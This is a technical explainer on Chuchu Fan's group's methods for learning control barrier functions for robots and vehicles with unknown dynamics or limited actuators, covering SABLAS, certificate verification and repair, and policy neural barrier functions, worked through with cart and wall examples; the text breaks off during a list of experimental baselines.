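# Chuchu Fan's learned safety methods for systems with unknown dynamics or limited inputs

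## Barrier functions, and why unknown dynamics and limited inputs make them hard to build

A control barrier function is a function of a machine's state, such as its position and speed, that engineers use to keep a robot, car or aircraft out of dangerous situations. If the function satisfies certain conditions at every relevant state, it is a certificate, or proof, that a controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, so nobody has to simulate the machine's future behavior to check. Engineers can write these functions by hand for simple machines. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as barrier functions for complicated ones.

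Chuchu Fan is an associate professor in MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics (AeroAstro), where she leads the REALM group. In MIT AeroAstro's *Certified Learning for Control*, the group says it builds tools that make learned controllers safer and produce "data-driven proofs (certificates)" of their correctness. It lists as an open question how much one must know about a system's model to construct a certificate. Fan put the aim more boldly in MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023), saying that "we give every machine learning algorithm a proof." This is more an ambition than a description, because a trained network is only a candidate certificate until someone checks it, and the check is often harder than the training.

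### The conditions and the safety filter

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment; for a cart on a track, position and velocity are enough. The input u is what the controller sets, for instance the acceleration, and U is the set of inputs that the actuators can deliver. The dynamics are the equations for how the state changes. For many vehicles and robots they are linear in the input:

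dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Some states are forbidden, such as those in which the cart has hit a wall. A barrier function B then has to satisfy two conditions:

1. B(x) > 0 at every forbidden state.
2. Wherever B(x) ≤ 0, some input u in U achieves ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −cB(x), where c is a positive constant.

The left side of the second condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves, so the condition caps that rate. It goes by the name of descent condition, although B may in fact rise while it is well below zero. With c = 1, B can climb by at most 5 per second when it stands at −5, by 0.1 per second at −0.1, and not at all at zero. Put exactly, the condition keeps the product of B and e^(ct) from growing, so B at time t is at most e^(−ct) times its starting value. A system that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore stays there, and since every forbidden state has B > 0, it never reaches one.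 The set of states with B ≤ 0 is forward-invariant, meaning that the controlled system never leaves it. (Some authors reverse the sign and make B positive on the safe side.)

The proof covers only starting states with B ≤ 0, so a function that is positive almost everywhere can be a valid barrier and still be useless.

In operation, B works through a safety filter. A nominal policy, the controller that pursues the task and may be unsafe, proposes an input u₀. The filter replaces it with the nearest input that meets the descent condition:

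minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over u in U, subject to ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −cB(x)

At any moment x is known, so u is the only unknown in the constraint, which becomes a single linear inequality. With a quadratic objective and upper and lower limits on u, this is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve many times a second. If u₀ already meets the condition, it is used unchanged. In their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) describe a certificate as a way of compiling long-term behaviour into a local property. A controller that uses one plans only one step ahead, and they report that it can run at least ten times as often as robust model-predictive control, which plans over a longer horizon.

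### What input limits do

All of this assumes that the quadratic program has a solution. Suppose a cart has position p and velocity v, and its acceleration a must lie between −1 and 1. A wall keeps the cart from moving below p = 0.

The obvious choice, B = −p, fails because its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the acceleration, so no input can influence it at that instant. The usual remedy is to include the velocity, for example B = −v − 2p. Then B ≤ 0 means v ≥ −2p, so the cart may approach the wall at a speed of up to twice its distance from it, and may not move toward the wall once it is there. (This assumes the cart starts on the safe side of the wall. At p = −1 and v = 3 the formula gives B = −1, so strictly the first condition fails too, and one has to require p ≥ 0 separately.) This would work if the motor were infinitely strong.

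If the cart is at p = 1 with v = −2, then B = 0, which counts as safe. The rate of change of B is −a − 2v, or −a + 4, and the descent condition requires it to be at most zero, so the cart needs an acceleration of at least 4. Its maximum is 1, so no permitted input satisfies the filter's constraint at a state where the filter is needed. Even at full braking, the cart needs a distance of v²/2 = 2 to stop, twice what is available, and it hits the wall at a speed of about 1.4.

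| Distance from the wall | Approach speed that B = −v − 2p allows | Highest speed from which the cart can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

The hand-made barrier is too cautious close to the wall and too permissive beyond a distance of 0.5. Changing the coefficient does not fix this. With B = −v − αp, holding B at zero takes an acceleration of α²p, which exceeds the cart's limit of 1 when p > 1/α². *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that only α = 0 is valid, which forbids all movement towards the wall. If the cart never goes beyond p = 100, α = 0.1 is also safe, but it limits the approach speed to 0.1 at a distance of 1, where the cart could stop from a speed of 1.41.

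Input limits make the problem hard. Without them, any function that is positive on the forbidden states works, provided the input always affects the function's rate of change, because a large enough input can then satisfy a linear inequality. According to So and colleagues, many papers on barrier functions leave out actuator limits for this reason.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is an exact method. For every state, it computes how bad the worst future moment will be under the best permitted controller. The states from which that controller can always avoid the forbidden region make up the largest set that any controller can keep safe (for the cart, p ≥ v²/2 whenever it moves towards the wall), and the computed function is itself a barrier function. But the standard solvers work on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the cart needs 10,000 points, a system with five state dimensions needs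 ten billion, and one with ten needs 10²⁰. The practical limit is about five dimensions, according to So and colleagues, whose own method exceeds it by evaluating one fixed policy instead of searching for the best one.

### Training a network as a barrier function

A neural network can stand in for B because training needs no grid. The recipe turns each condition into a penalty that is zero when the condition holds and grows with the violation. Writing [z]₊ for the larger of z and 0, the usual penalties are:

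- on forbidden states, [ε − B(x)]₊, with ε a small positive margin, which pushes B above zero;
- on states labelled safe, [B(x)]₊, which pushes B to zero or below;
- on all sampled states, [dB/dt + cB(x)]₊, which enforces the descent condition for the input that the controller applies.

The training program samples many states at random, adds up the penalties and adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent. In one example, Dawson and colleagues train a barrier function for a satellite that must stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from a target. The state has six dimensions, the network has two hidden layers of 256 units, and the program samples 100,000 states. Their variant of the third penalty takes the filter into account by solving the quadratic program at each sampled state with some slack in the constraint, and penalising the slack. This penalty can also account for actuator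 limits, because the constraint needs slack in states where the motors are too weak to satisfy it.

The second penalty is needed even though neither of the two conditions on B mentions safe states. Without it, as So and colleagues explain, a function that is positive everywhere but falls steadily as the system settles towards a resting point can score almost zero on the other two penalties while admitting no safe state. The engineer therefore has to label some states as safe, which brings back the original difficulty. If the engineer labels the state p = 1, v = −2 as safe, no function can satisfy all the penalties at once, and training ends in a compromise that breaks the descent condition somewhere. If too few states are labelled safe, the barrier is valid but overly conservative. The right labels are the set that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability would compute, and having that set would make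 the network unnecessary.

### Where unknown dynamics get in the way

Only the descent penalty involves the dynamics, since the other two can be computed from labelled states alone. This causes a problem when a second network π, the controller, is trained alongside B for a black-box system, one that engineers can run and observe without knowing its equations.

Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, set out the problem. Of the three penalties, the descent penalty is the only one that depends on the controller, so it is the only one that can teach the controller anything about safety. Its value is easy to estimate without equations: observe the system at two moments a short time apart, evaluate B at both, and divide the difference by the time elapsed. Gradient descent needs more than the value, however. It needs to know how the penalty would change if a weight w in the controller changed, and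 by the chain rule that depends on the product

∇B(x) · (effect of u on dx/dt) · (effect of w on u)

The first and last factors come from the two networks, which the training software can differentiate. The middle factor, g(x), is unknown in a black-box system. For the cart, knowing g(x) amounts to knowing that acceleration changes velocity. A recording of one run shows where the cart went, but not where it would have gone if it had braked slightly harder.

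The measured penalty can still train B, but Qin and colleagues warn that a B trained this way may have no corresponding safe controller. Their method, SABLAS, takes the missing factor from an approximate model. Unknown dynamics also complicate the safety filter, because its constraint includes both f and g.

### Turning a trained network into a proof

Even if the equations are exact and the final loss is zero, training establishes the barrier conditions only at the sampled states. Oswin So and colleagues state that they cannot claim a safety guarantee for a learned barrier whose descent condition has not been verified. Several methods can extend the conditions to the remaining states, but they differ in the effort they require and the guarantees they provide.

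The easiest guarantee to obtain is a statistical error bound. If the barrier conditions hold with some margin on a large number of tested states, learning theory bounds, with high probability, how often they can fail elsewhere. This requires little beyond the training code, and for a black-box system, observed transitions can replace the equations. However, the bound does not guarantee that the conditions hold at any particular state, and a rare violation may occur in a state that a vehicle reaches when something else has already gone wrong.

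Sampling on a regular grid can prove that the condition also holds between the sampled states if one has a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the tested quantity can change across states. The condition must hold at every grid point by a margin larger than the quantity could change before the next point. However, the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, and a worst-case bound can make the test fail even when the condition holds. For an unknown system, the bound itself also has to be justified.

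Formal solvers search for a counterexample, a state where a condition fails. If they find one, the training program adds it to the data and continues training. If they prove that none exists, the network is a certificate. Failing to find a counterexample, for example by random trials, doesn't prove that none exists. The solvers need explicit formulas for the network and the dynamics, and their running time typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. When Dawson and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, researchers had demonstrated one kind of solver on certificate networks of 16 neurons and another on networks of up to 30, far fewer than the 512 in the satellite network.

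Network size has become much less of an obstacle to verification since 2022. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). On each simplex they compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics, taking the input limits into account. If the bounds show that the conditions hold throughout the simplex, it is verified. If they show a violation, the network is not a barrier function. Otherwise the program cuts the simplex in two along its longest edge and tries again. This took 1.7 seconds on a network with two layers of 64 neurons, compared with 635 seconds for the established solver dReal. On a network with 512 hidden neurons it took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time. The dimension of the system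 is still an obstacle. The benchmarks have only two to four state dimensions, and the slowest needed 36 minutes and about three million simplices for a network of just 128 neurons.

A proof of this kind applies only to the equations it assumes. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) note that existing certificates for learned controllers hold only for fixed, undisturbed dynamics. By training for robustness, they increased the certified disturbance by a factor of up to 4.6 on two small tasks, an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional docking manoeuvre.

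*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) shows that one class of systems can be formally proven safe without equations, using only simulator queries. The largest system it certifies is an oscillator network with 13,659 states. The systems must be monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers the state that follows. The cart qualifies, since a cart that starts further from the wall, or moving away from it faster, stays further away. The forbidden set must have a matching shape, in which every state beyond a forbidden one is also forbidden. This holds for a wall at the end of a track but not for an obstacle that a drone can pass on either side. Because of this ordering, checks at the edges of finitely many cells are enough to establish what happens inside them, and under mild assumptions the number of queries grows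 only in proportion to the dimension. Alavi and colleagues report that the number of samples grows exponentially for black-box methods that cannot use such structure.

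## SABLAS: learning a certificate and a controller without the system's equations

SABLAS trains two networks together, a barrier function B and a controller π that should satisfy B's descent condition on the real system. After training, π controls the system without a safety filter. Qin and colleagues assume that engineers can run the black-box system, or a simulator of it, as often as they like, and can recognise a forbidden state. To train the controller without knowing g(x), SABLAS combines two estimates of how fast B changes, neither of which is good enough alone.

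### Three estimates of how fast B changes

Suppose the system is in state x, the controller applies the input π(x), and a short time Δt later the system is in state x⁺. The observed estimate of B's rate of change is

(B(x⁺) − B(x)) / Δt

Its value is correct up to an error that goes to zero with Δt, but x⁺ is a recorded number, so no gradient reaches the controller.

The nominal estimate instead uses a predicted next state, x̂ = x + f̂(x, π(x))Δt, where f̂ is a differentiable model that engineers first fit to data from the system. The software can differentiate the estimate, (B(x̂) − B(x)) / Δt, with respect to the controller's weights. However, any error in f̂ also affects the estimate, so a controller can bring this penalty to zero while violating the descent condition on the real system.

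SABLAS constructs a next state from both:

x̄ = x̂ + sg(x⁺ − x̂)

Here sg is the stop-gradient operation (`detach` in the software library PyTorch). It returns its argument unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when it differentiates. In computing the value, x̂ cancels and x̄ equals x⁺, the observed state. In computing the gradient, the correction x⁺ − x̂ counts as a constant, so only the model's prediction x̂ varies with the controller. The descent penalty becomes

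[(B(x̄) − B(x)) / Δt + cB(x)]₊

The model therefore supplies only the missing factor in the chain rule, the effect of u on dx/dt. The gradient for B's own weights does not involve that factor, so it can be computed without the model.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. A vehicle is at distance s from a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away, so B = 1 − s. The input u is its velocity, so the true dynamics are ds/dt = u, but the nominal model is ds/dt = 0.8u. With c = 1, the descent condition limits the approach speed to s − 1. At s = 1.5 the limit is 0.5, so the controller's choice of u = −0.6 is too fast.

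| Estimate | Rate of change of B | Penalty | Gradient of the penalty with respect to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed next state | 0.6 | 0.1 | none |
| Nominal model | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| SABLAS | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| True equations | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1 |

Under the nominal model, the vehicle appears to approach at 0.48, which is within the limit, so training on that model would leave the controller unchanged. SABLAS gets the true penalty of 0.1. Its gradient is negative, so raising u lowers the penalty by slowing the approach. If a training step changes u by 0.1 times the gradient, SABLAS moves u to −0.52, while the same step computed with the true equations would move it to −0.5.

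### The training loop

The full loss has four terms. The first three are the descent penalty, a penalty on starting states where B is above zero, and a penalty on forbidden states where B is below zero. The fourth is λ‖π(x) − π₀(x)‖², where π₀ is the nominal policy and λ is a constant weight. Without this fourth term, the loss would not train the controller to go anywhere.

A function that is zero everywhere incurs no penalty from the three safety terms as printed, which cover starting states, forbidden states and transitions, but it doesn't separate safe states from forbidden ones. Small margins, like the ε in the usual penalties, rule this out. Yang and Sibai (2024) include such margins when they write out the SABLAS loss in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*.

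Training runs for 2,000 rounds. In each round of Qin and colleagues' algorithm, the program empties its data set, runs the real system for one episode with the current controller, and takes 100 gradient steps on the recorded transitions. Fresh data matter because the updated controller will visit different states. Yang and Sibai wanted to train a SABLAS barrier on a fixed set of simulated driving accidents, but could run only the first round because they couldn't generate new trajectories. In their comparison, a method that learns directly which inputs are unsafe, without a dynamics model, detected unsafe inputs better than this reduced form of SABLAS.

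Within a round, the recorded next states become outdated because the controller changes with every gradient step, but x⁺ still reflects the input that the old controller chose. Since x̂ cancels from the value of x̄, the computed rate of change for a given B stays the same whatever the controller now does. In the wall example, u might already have risen to −0.45, where the true penalty is zero, while the computed penalty is still 0.1 and its gradient still −0.8. This error makes the vehicle more cautious than necessary. In the reverse error, which is more worrying, a state where the old input met the condition contributes no penalty and no gradient, even if later steps have made the controller too fast there.

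The next episode exposes both errors, so under the published algorithm a next state can be out of date for at most 100 steps. At the learning rate that Qin and colleagues use, those steps move each weight by at most about 0.01. Their settings give 10⁶ samples over 2,000 rounds, or 500 per round, but the batch size is 1,024. Either the batches are smaller in practice or repeat some states, or the program keeps data from earlier rounds, in which case next states would stay out of date for longer. The instructions for the public code, MIT-REALM's *Safe Control for Black-box Dynamical Systems via Neural Barrier Certificates*, list only two steps in order, fitting the dynamics and then training the barrier function and controller. They do not specify whether the program reruns the simulator after each gradient step, which would remove the problem.

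### What Theorem 1 proves

In Theorem 1, Qin and colleagues prove that the SABLAS penalty has a gradient with respect to the controller's weights and that its value approaches the true descent penalty as Δt goes to zero. The gradient exists because f̂ is differentiable, and the limit holds because x̄ equals x⁺.

Theorem 1 does not guarantee that the gradient points in the right direction. Suppose the nominal model in the wall example had the wrong sign, −0.8u. The computed penalty would still be 0.1, since its value does not depend on the model, but the gradient would be +0.8. The same training step would then move u from −0.6 to −0.68 and raise the true penalty to 0.18. The theorem applies to any nominal model, including this one and even one that ignores u, whose gradient exists but is always zero.

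At a single state, a small step in u lowers the true penalty only if the SABLAS gradient and the true gradient are less than 90 degrees apart. With one input, they need only have the same sign. A model can be wrong by a large factor and still change the controller in the right direction, so SABLAS plausibly tolerates considerable error.

Qin and colleagues measure model error as the average size of the mistake in the predicted dx/dt, divided by the average size of dx/dt. In their main experiments this was always below 0.2, and they had no difficulty fitting models that accurate. (The wall example, with 0.8u in place of u, has an error of exactly 0.2.) But a model can have a low error and still get the effect of the input wrong. For example, suppose a boat drifts on a current at 2 metres per second, and its engine adds or subtracts at most 0.1. A model that gets the current right but the engine's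 effect backwards has an error of only about 0.1, and every gradient it supplies points the wrong way.

A model fitted to sensible data is unlikely to be that bad. The data have to include inputs that vary independently of the state, so that the fit can separate the input's effect from what would have happened without it. For this reason, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) draw actuator values at random when collecting data for the dynamics model in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*. DGPPO, a later method from Fan's group, estimates the controller's gradient by reinforcement learning and needs no nominal model.

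Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient is not exactly the one a perfect model would give, but argue that minimising the penalty still contributes directly to satisfying the descent condition. This is true if training succeeds in minimising the penalty, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem does make the penalty a reliable measure of success, because if it reaches zero on fresh data, the descent condition holds at those states on the real system, up to the error from the finite time step. A zero penalty computed from the nominal model alone would not show this.

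### Simulations

All the experiments are simulated. In one, a delivery drone flies through a city among 1,024 other drones. Its state has eight dimensions (position, velocity, roll and pitch), and the controller sets two angular accelerations and the vertical thrust. In the other, a ship with a six-dimensional state moves through a valley among 32 other ships. There are fewer ships because they are large, slow to turn and unable to pass above one another. Both networks also receive the states of the eight nearest vehicles. The other vehicles stand still during training, and the tests include stationary and moving ones.

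Qin and colleagues compare SABLAS with CPO (constrained policy optimisation), PPO-Safe and TRPO-Safe, three reinforcement-learning methods that maximise a reward while limiting a safety cost. Over 50 random runs per method, only SABLAS had both a high safety rate and a high rate of reaching the goal. The other methods' controllers tended to brake when another vehicle came close and then ran out of time. SABLAS used 10⁶ samples, plus 10⁴ to fit a linear model of the drone or 10⁵ to fit a small network for the ship. The other methods used 10⁷ samples.

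The tenfold saving may be partly due to the set-up. SABLAS imitated a ready-made goal-reaching policy through the fourth term of its loss, whereas the reinforcement-learning methods learned from a reward equal to the negative distance to the goal. The comparison shows that SABLAS as a whole works better on these tasks, but not how much of the gain comes from the barrier function.

The safety figure also needs some care. Qin and colleagues first compute the absolute safety rate, the share of time that the vehicle spends outside the forbidden states. They then compare it with the rate of the nominal policy:

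relative safety rate = (absolute rate − nominal policy's rate) / (1 − nominal policy's rate)

If the nominal policy is safe 90% of the time and the learned controller 99%, the relative rate is 0.9, because the controller has removed nine-tenths of the unsafe time. A value of 1 means no unsafe time, and SABLAS came close to that. But the rate measures time, not the share of runs without a collision. If each of 50 runs lasted 100 seconds and included half a second in a forbidden state, the absolute safety rate would be 99.5%, even though every run would include a collision.

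In an ablation of the stop-gradient construction, Qin and colleagues varied the error in the drone's nominal model, trained controllers with SABLAS and with the nominal estimate alone, and tested them among stationary drones. Controllers trained with SABLAS kept a high safety rate even at large errors, while those trained with the nominal estimate alone did worse. This is the paper's best evidence that the gradient usually points in a useful direction, though it covers only one vehicle and one setting.

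### Limits that the authors state

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that zero penalties in training do not make B a certificate. The statistical bound on violations applies only when the test states come from the same distribution as the training states, and they know of no bound for other cases. The bound does not cover their tests with moving vehicles, because all the other vehicles stood still in training, so the good results in those tests are only empirical. The researchers also expect the nominal model's error to reduce safety, despite the tolerance they found in the ablation.

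The observed estimate divides the small difference between two readings by the short time between them, which magnifies sensor noise on real hardware. If each position reading can be off by 1 centimetre, the velocity computed from two readings a tenth of a second apart can be off by 0.2 metres per second. If the readings are a hundredth of a second apart, it can be off by 2 metres per second. Under Theorem 1, the time step should be as short as possible, but shorter steps magnify the noise more. Qin and colleagues suggest filtering the measurements. They also argue that moderate noise may help, because the barrier function then has to satisfy its conditions under disturbance. When noise dominates, they expect training to have trouble converging.

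### An independent test of the certificate

The SABLAS paper reports how the controller behaves in experiments, but not how often the trained B satisfies the conditions that would make it a certificate. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, measured this on the drone and ship tasks, using the SABLAS code.

Their controller kept the drone out of forbidden states 93.99% of the time. B was at or below zero 87.03% of the time, and the descent condition held only 45.38% of the time. B therefore could not serve as a proof of safety, even though the controller was mostly safe.

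The wall example shows that a vehicle can break the descent condition and still stay safe. A vehicle that always approaches at 1.25 times its remaining margin, s − 1, breaks the condition at every distance, because the limit with c = 1 is the margin itself. Yet it slows down as it gets closer and never crosses the 1-metre line, and the same B is a valid certificate for it with c = 1.25. The drone, however, did enter forbidden states. It also spent 13% of its time in states with B above zero. A valid barrier function would have kept it out of those states if it started with B at or below zero.

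These figures do not contradict the near-perfect results of Qin and colleagues, because the starting networks were different. Yu and colleagues report initialising theirs with 10⁴ state samples, rather than the 10⁶ used in the original training, because they wanted a flawed controller to repair.

To repair the controller and B, a monitoring program runs the system from 1,000 random starting states and flags every state that is forbidden or at which B breaks one of its conditions. It estimates B's rate of change from consecutive observations a tenth of a second apart. The flagged states become new training data for both networks. A second version, the predictive monitor, estimates how soon the system could reach such a state, given a limit on its acceleration, and can flag the state in advance. For comparison, Yu and colleagues also tried a monitor that flags only forbidden states.

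| Monitor | States flagged | Time outside forbidden states | Time with B ≤ 0 | Time that the descent condition held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting networks) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Forbidden states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Certificate violations | 548 | 99.13% | 100.00% | 90.66% |
| Predicted violations | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100.00% | 91.67% |

Monitoring the certificate clearly helps. With a stricter setting, the predictive monitor flagged only 146 states, yet retraining on them raised the safety rate to 99.06%, well above what the simple monitor achieved with six times as many. Even an invalid B can be a useful warning signal, because a state where B breaks its conditions often comes before a collision, while the controller can still learn from it. By the time the drone is in a forbidden state, the mistake is several seconds old.

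The repaired B is still not a certificate, because its descent condition fails about 9% of the time. B was also at or below zero 100% of the time, while the drone was in forbidden states 0.87% of the time. If both figures come from the same 50 test runs, B must have been at or below zero in some forbidden states, which violates the most basic condition on a barrier function. The remaining unsafe time is not negligible either, at about one second in a 120-second run, the length of the monitored drone runs.

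On the ship task, the SABLAS controller was safe nearly 100% of the time, but the certificate B often violated its conditions. This is the clearest case of a safe controller with a bad certificate, and it shows why B needs its own check even when the safety rate in simulation is high. Yu and colleagues kept the controller fixed and retrained only B. After 15,000 monitored runs the violations were much rarer, and a second round with 20,000 more runs reduced them further.

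Yu and colleagues offer no guarantee for the repaired networks. A repair could in principle make a controller worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

Vamsi and colleagues object to the loss SABLAS uses. They argue that because safety enters as a penalty, the optimiser trades it against progress towards the goal and meets neither exactly. Actuator limits have the same problem. On a benchmark with a double integrator, a system whose input is an acceleration, like the cart's, SABLAS kept the input within its limits in only 53.38% of episodes. The method of Vamsi and colleagues did so in every episode, because it solves a small optimisation problem at each control step with the actuator limits as hard bounds. When those limits conflict with the learned barrier, the method relaxes the barrier constraint.

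## Policy neural barrier functions: learning a safety filter that respects input limits

SABLAS relies on training penalties to enforce every requirement, including the actuator limits, and Vamsi's benchmark shows how unreliable that can be. Oswin So and colleagues build the limits into the definition of the barrier function instead. They fix a controller that only uses permitted inputs, and train a network to predict how close the system will come to an unsafe state if that controller takes over. They call the result a policy neural control barrier function, or PNCBF.

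### The problem with labelling safe states

The usual training penalties depend on states labelled as safe, and training gives poor results if the labelled set is too large or too small. When So and colleagues looked at how earlier papers chose the labels, they found no reliable procedure. Some papers used the set of starting states, some assumed a safe set was available without explaining how to find one, and one checked whether the nominal policy avoided collisions for a fixed number of steps. A state can pass that last test and still be unsafe, because the collision may come one step later.

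An earlier method, from Liu, Liu and Dolan's *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2022), needed only one state known to be safe. It trains a barrier against a second program, the critic, which searches the edge of the safe set for states where even the best permitted input lets B rise. Training then adjusts the network to remove those failures. Because B's rate of change is linear in the input, the best input is always at a corner of the permitted set, so the critic compares only a few inputs. On a simulated ten-dimensional system, a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, the descent condition held at 99% of the tested edge states, against 79% for a hand-designed barrier.

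This training alone could shrink the safe set until the condition became easy to satisfy, so Liu and colleagues add a term that rewards a larger set. But according to So and colleagues, this term is never zero, even for the best possible barrier. The optimiser can therefore always lower the loss by enlarging the set and violating the descent condition somewhere, so the engineer has to find a weight that balances the two. They also consider training the network against the critic brittle in practice.

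### Why the policy value function is a barrier function

Let h be the avoid function, which is positive exactly on the forbidden states, and let π be the design policy, the fixed controller whose future behaviour the network will predict. (So and colleagues call it the nominal policy, but it need not be the controller that the filter later corrects.) The policy value function is the largest value that h ever reaches if π controls the system from state x₀ onwards:

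V(x₀) = sup over t ≥ 0 of h(x_t)

So and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that V is a barrier function. The argument has three steps.

1. The present moment, t = 0, is one of the moments that the supremum covers, so V(x) ≥ h(x). Every forbidden state has h > 0 and therefore V > 0.
2. While π is in control, V never rises. Whatever lies ahead of the system one second from now also lies ahead of it now, so the worst moment still to come can only stay the same or, once it has passed, become less bad.
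3. Wherever V ≤ 0, the bound −cV in the descent condition is zero or more. Under π the rate of change of V is at most zero, so π(x) satisfies the condition, and π(x) is a permitted input.

The third step deals with the input limits. The hand-made barrier for the cart failed because its descent condition could require more braking than the motor had. With V, the input π would choose is always within the limits and satisfies the condition. The proof holds for every positive c, so an engineer can change c without retraining the network.

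### The braking example, solved

For the cart, h = −p. Take full braking as the design policy. A cart moving towards the wall then travels a further v²/2 before it stops, so for v below 0

V = −p + v²/2

and for v ≥ 0, V = −p, because the cart never gets closer to the wall than it is now. A positive V is the distance by which the cart would overrun the wall, and a negative V is the distance it would have to spare.

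At p = 1 and v = −2, the state that the hand-made barrier wrongly accepted, V = 1 and the state is rejected. At p = 1 and v = −1, V = −0.5 and the state is accepted. The rate of change of V is |v|(1 − a), so with c = 1 the descent condition there is 1 − a ≤ 0.5, and the filter requires an acceleration of at least 0.5. The same calculation for other speeds, again at a distance of 1 and with c = 1, gives:

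| Approach speed | V | Accelerations the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.92 | any |
| 0.5 | −0.875 | −0.75 or more |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 or more |
| 1.2 | −0.28 | 0.77 or more |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1 (full braking) |
| 2 | 1 | outside the safe set |

The filter tightens gradually and never requires more than the motor can deliver. At a speed of 1, it would require 0.95 with c = 0.1 and would not intervene with c = 10.

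No permitted controller stops the cart sooner than full braking, so here the states with V ≤ 0 are the largest set that any controller can keep safe, the same set that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives. A weaker design policy gives a smaller set. If π brakes at half strength, the stopping distance is v² and V = −p + v². This is still a valid barrier function, but its safe set excludes the state p = 1, v = −1.2, from which the cart could stop under full braking with a distance of 0.28 left.

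### Training on simulated runs

Few systems have a formula for V, so So and colleagues learn it from simulated runs, or rollouts. The program starts the system in many different states, lets π control it for a time T, and stores three things from each run: the starting state x₀, the largest h during the run, and the final state x_T. The network V_θ is then trained by regression to match

target = max{largest h during the run, V_θ(x_T)}

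The training target uses the network's own estimate at x_T to account for everything after the run ends, so a finite run can train the network to predict over an infinite horizon. The loss is the squared difference between V_θ(x₀) and this target, with no safe labels and no descent penalty.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that So and Fan co-wrote, adds two practical details. The software treats the target as a constant when it differentiates the loss. If π steers the system towards a resting point, most of the recorded states lie close to that point, so the software samples the starting states of the runs more often than the later ones.

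However, a wrong estimate of V can match this target. Suppose that the cart is parked 1 metre from the wall and π leaves it there, so h is always −1 and the correct V is −1. The target is then max{−1, V_θ}, which any estimate of −1 or more matches. A network that outputs the same large number for every state therefore has zero loss but classifies no state as safe.

To exclude such solutions, So and colleagues introduce a discount rate λ and learn

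V_λ(x₀) = sup over t ≥ 0 of [∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) h(x_s) ds + e^(−λt) h(x_t)]

Integration by parts turns the bracket into h(x₀) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λs) (dh/ds) ds, which shows that a future rise in h counts for less the later it comes. With λ = 0 the discounted value is V, and as λ grows it approaches h, which depends only on the current state. For the parked cart, if e^(−λT) = 0.9, the target becomes max{−1, −0.1 + 0.9V_θ}. An estimate of 5 now has a target of 4.4, an estimate of 4.4 has a target of 3.86, and the estimates converge to −1, the only value that equals its own target.

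The discounted value V_λ, however, is not a barrier function. It gives too little weight to later collisions, so it can accept states from which a collision is already unavoidable. At p = 1 and v = −1.5, the cart needs a distance of 1.125 to stop, so V = 0.125, but with λ = 0.5 the discounted value is about −0.11. If c = 1, even full braking would violate the descent condition at this state. During training, So and colleagues therefore start with a small λ and gradually lower it to zero. In this example, a small remaining λ causes little error. At λ = 0.01 and a distance of 1, the discounted value near the edge of the safe set is only about 0.005 too low.

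Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) show in *VertexCBF* that the undiscounted equation for the best possible controller has the same flaw, since constants also satisfy it. They keep the equation and exclude the constants by adding estimates of the correct values at some states, which they get by searching through sequences of extreme inputs. This method needs no design policy, but the search needs a model of the dynamics.

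### Reusing the filter as the next design policy

By Theorem 2, if V is exact, the filter keeps the system safe starting from at least every state where the design policy π it was derived from would, whatever nominal policy it corrects. This is because the states from which π stays safe are exactly those with V ≤ 0, and since V is a barrier function, the filter never lets the system leave that set. Oswin So and colleagues compare this to distillation, because V extracts information about safety from π and makes it available to any other controller. For example, the safe set of a cautious autopilot could be used to filter an aggressive one.

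A poor design policy may be safe from very few states, in which case Theorem 2 guarantees little. To address this, So and colleagues use policy iteration. They take the filtered controller as the new design policy, learn its value function, build a new filter from that, and repeat. By Theorem 2, the safe set cannot shrink from one round to the next.

So and colleagues hope that the safe set will grow, because the descent condition still pushes V down outside it. For example, from p = 1 and v = −1.2, the half-strength brake would overrun the wall by 0.44. A filter built on its value function, with c = 1, requires an acceleration of at least 0.68 there instead of 0.5. If the cart always applies the least braking that the filter permits, the overrun falls below 0.1. The state is still unsafe, so an improvement in V need not enlarge the safe set. In the experiments the safe set did grow, and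 on a double integrator (the cart's dynamics) it covered nearly all of the true safe set after two rounds. Policy iteration converges quickly under certain assumptions for ordinary costs that add up over time, but So and colleagues do not know whether that result carries over to a maximum over time.

### Experiments

So and colleagues compare their filter with five kinds of baseline:

- a neural barrier trained with labelled safe states, using a set around the system's resting point as the labels;
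- the input-limited neural barrier of Liu and colleagues;
- a hand-made barrier that ignores input limits;
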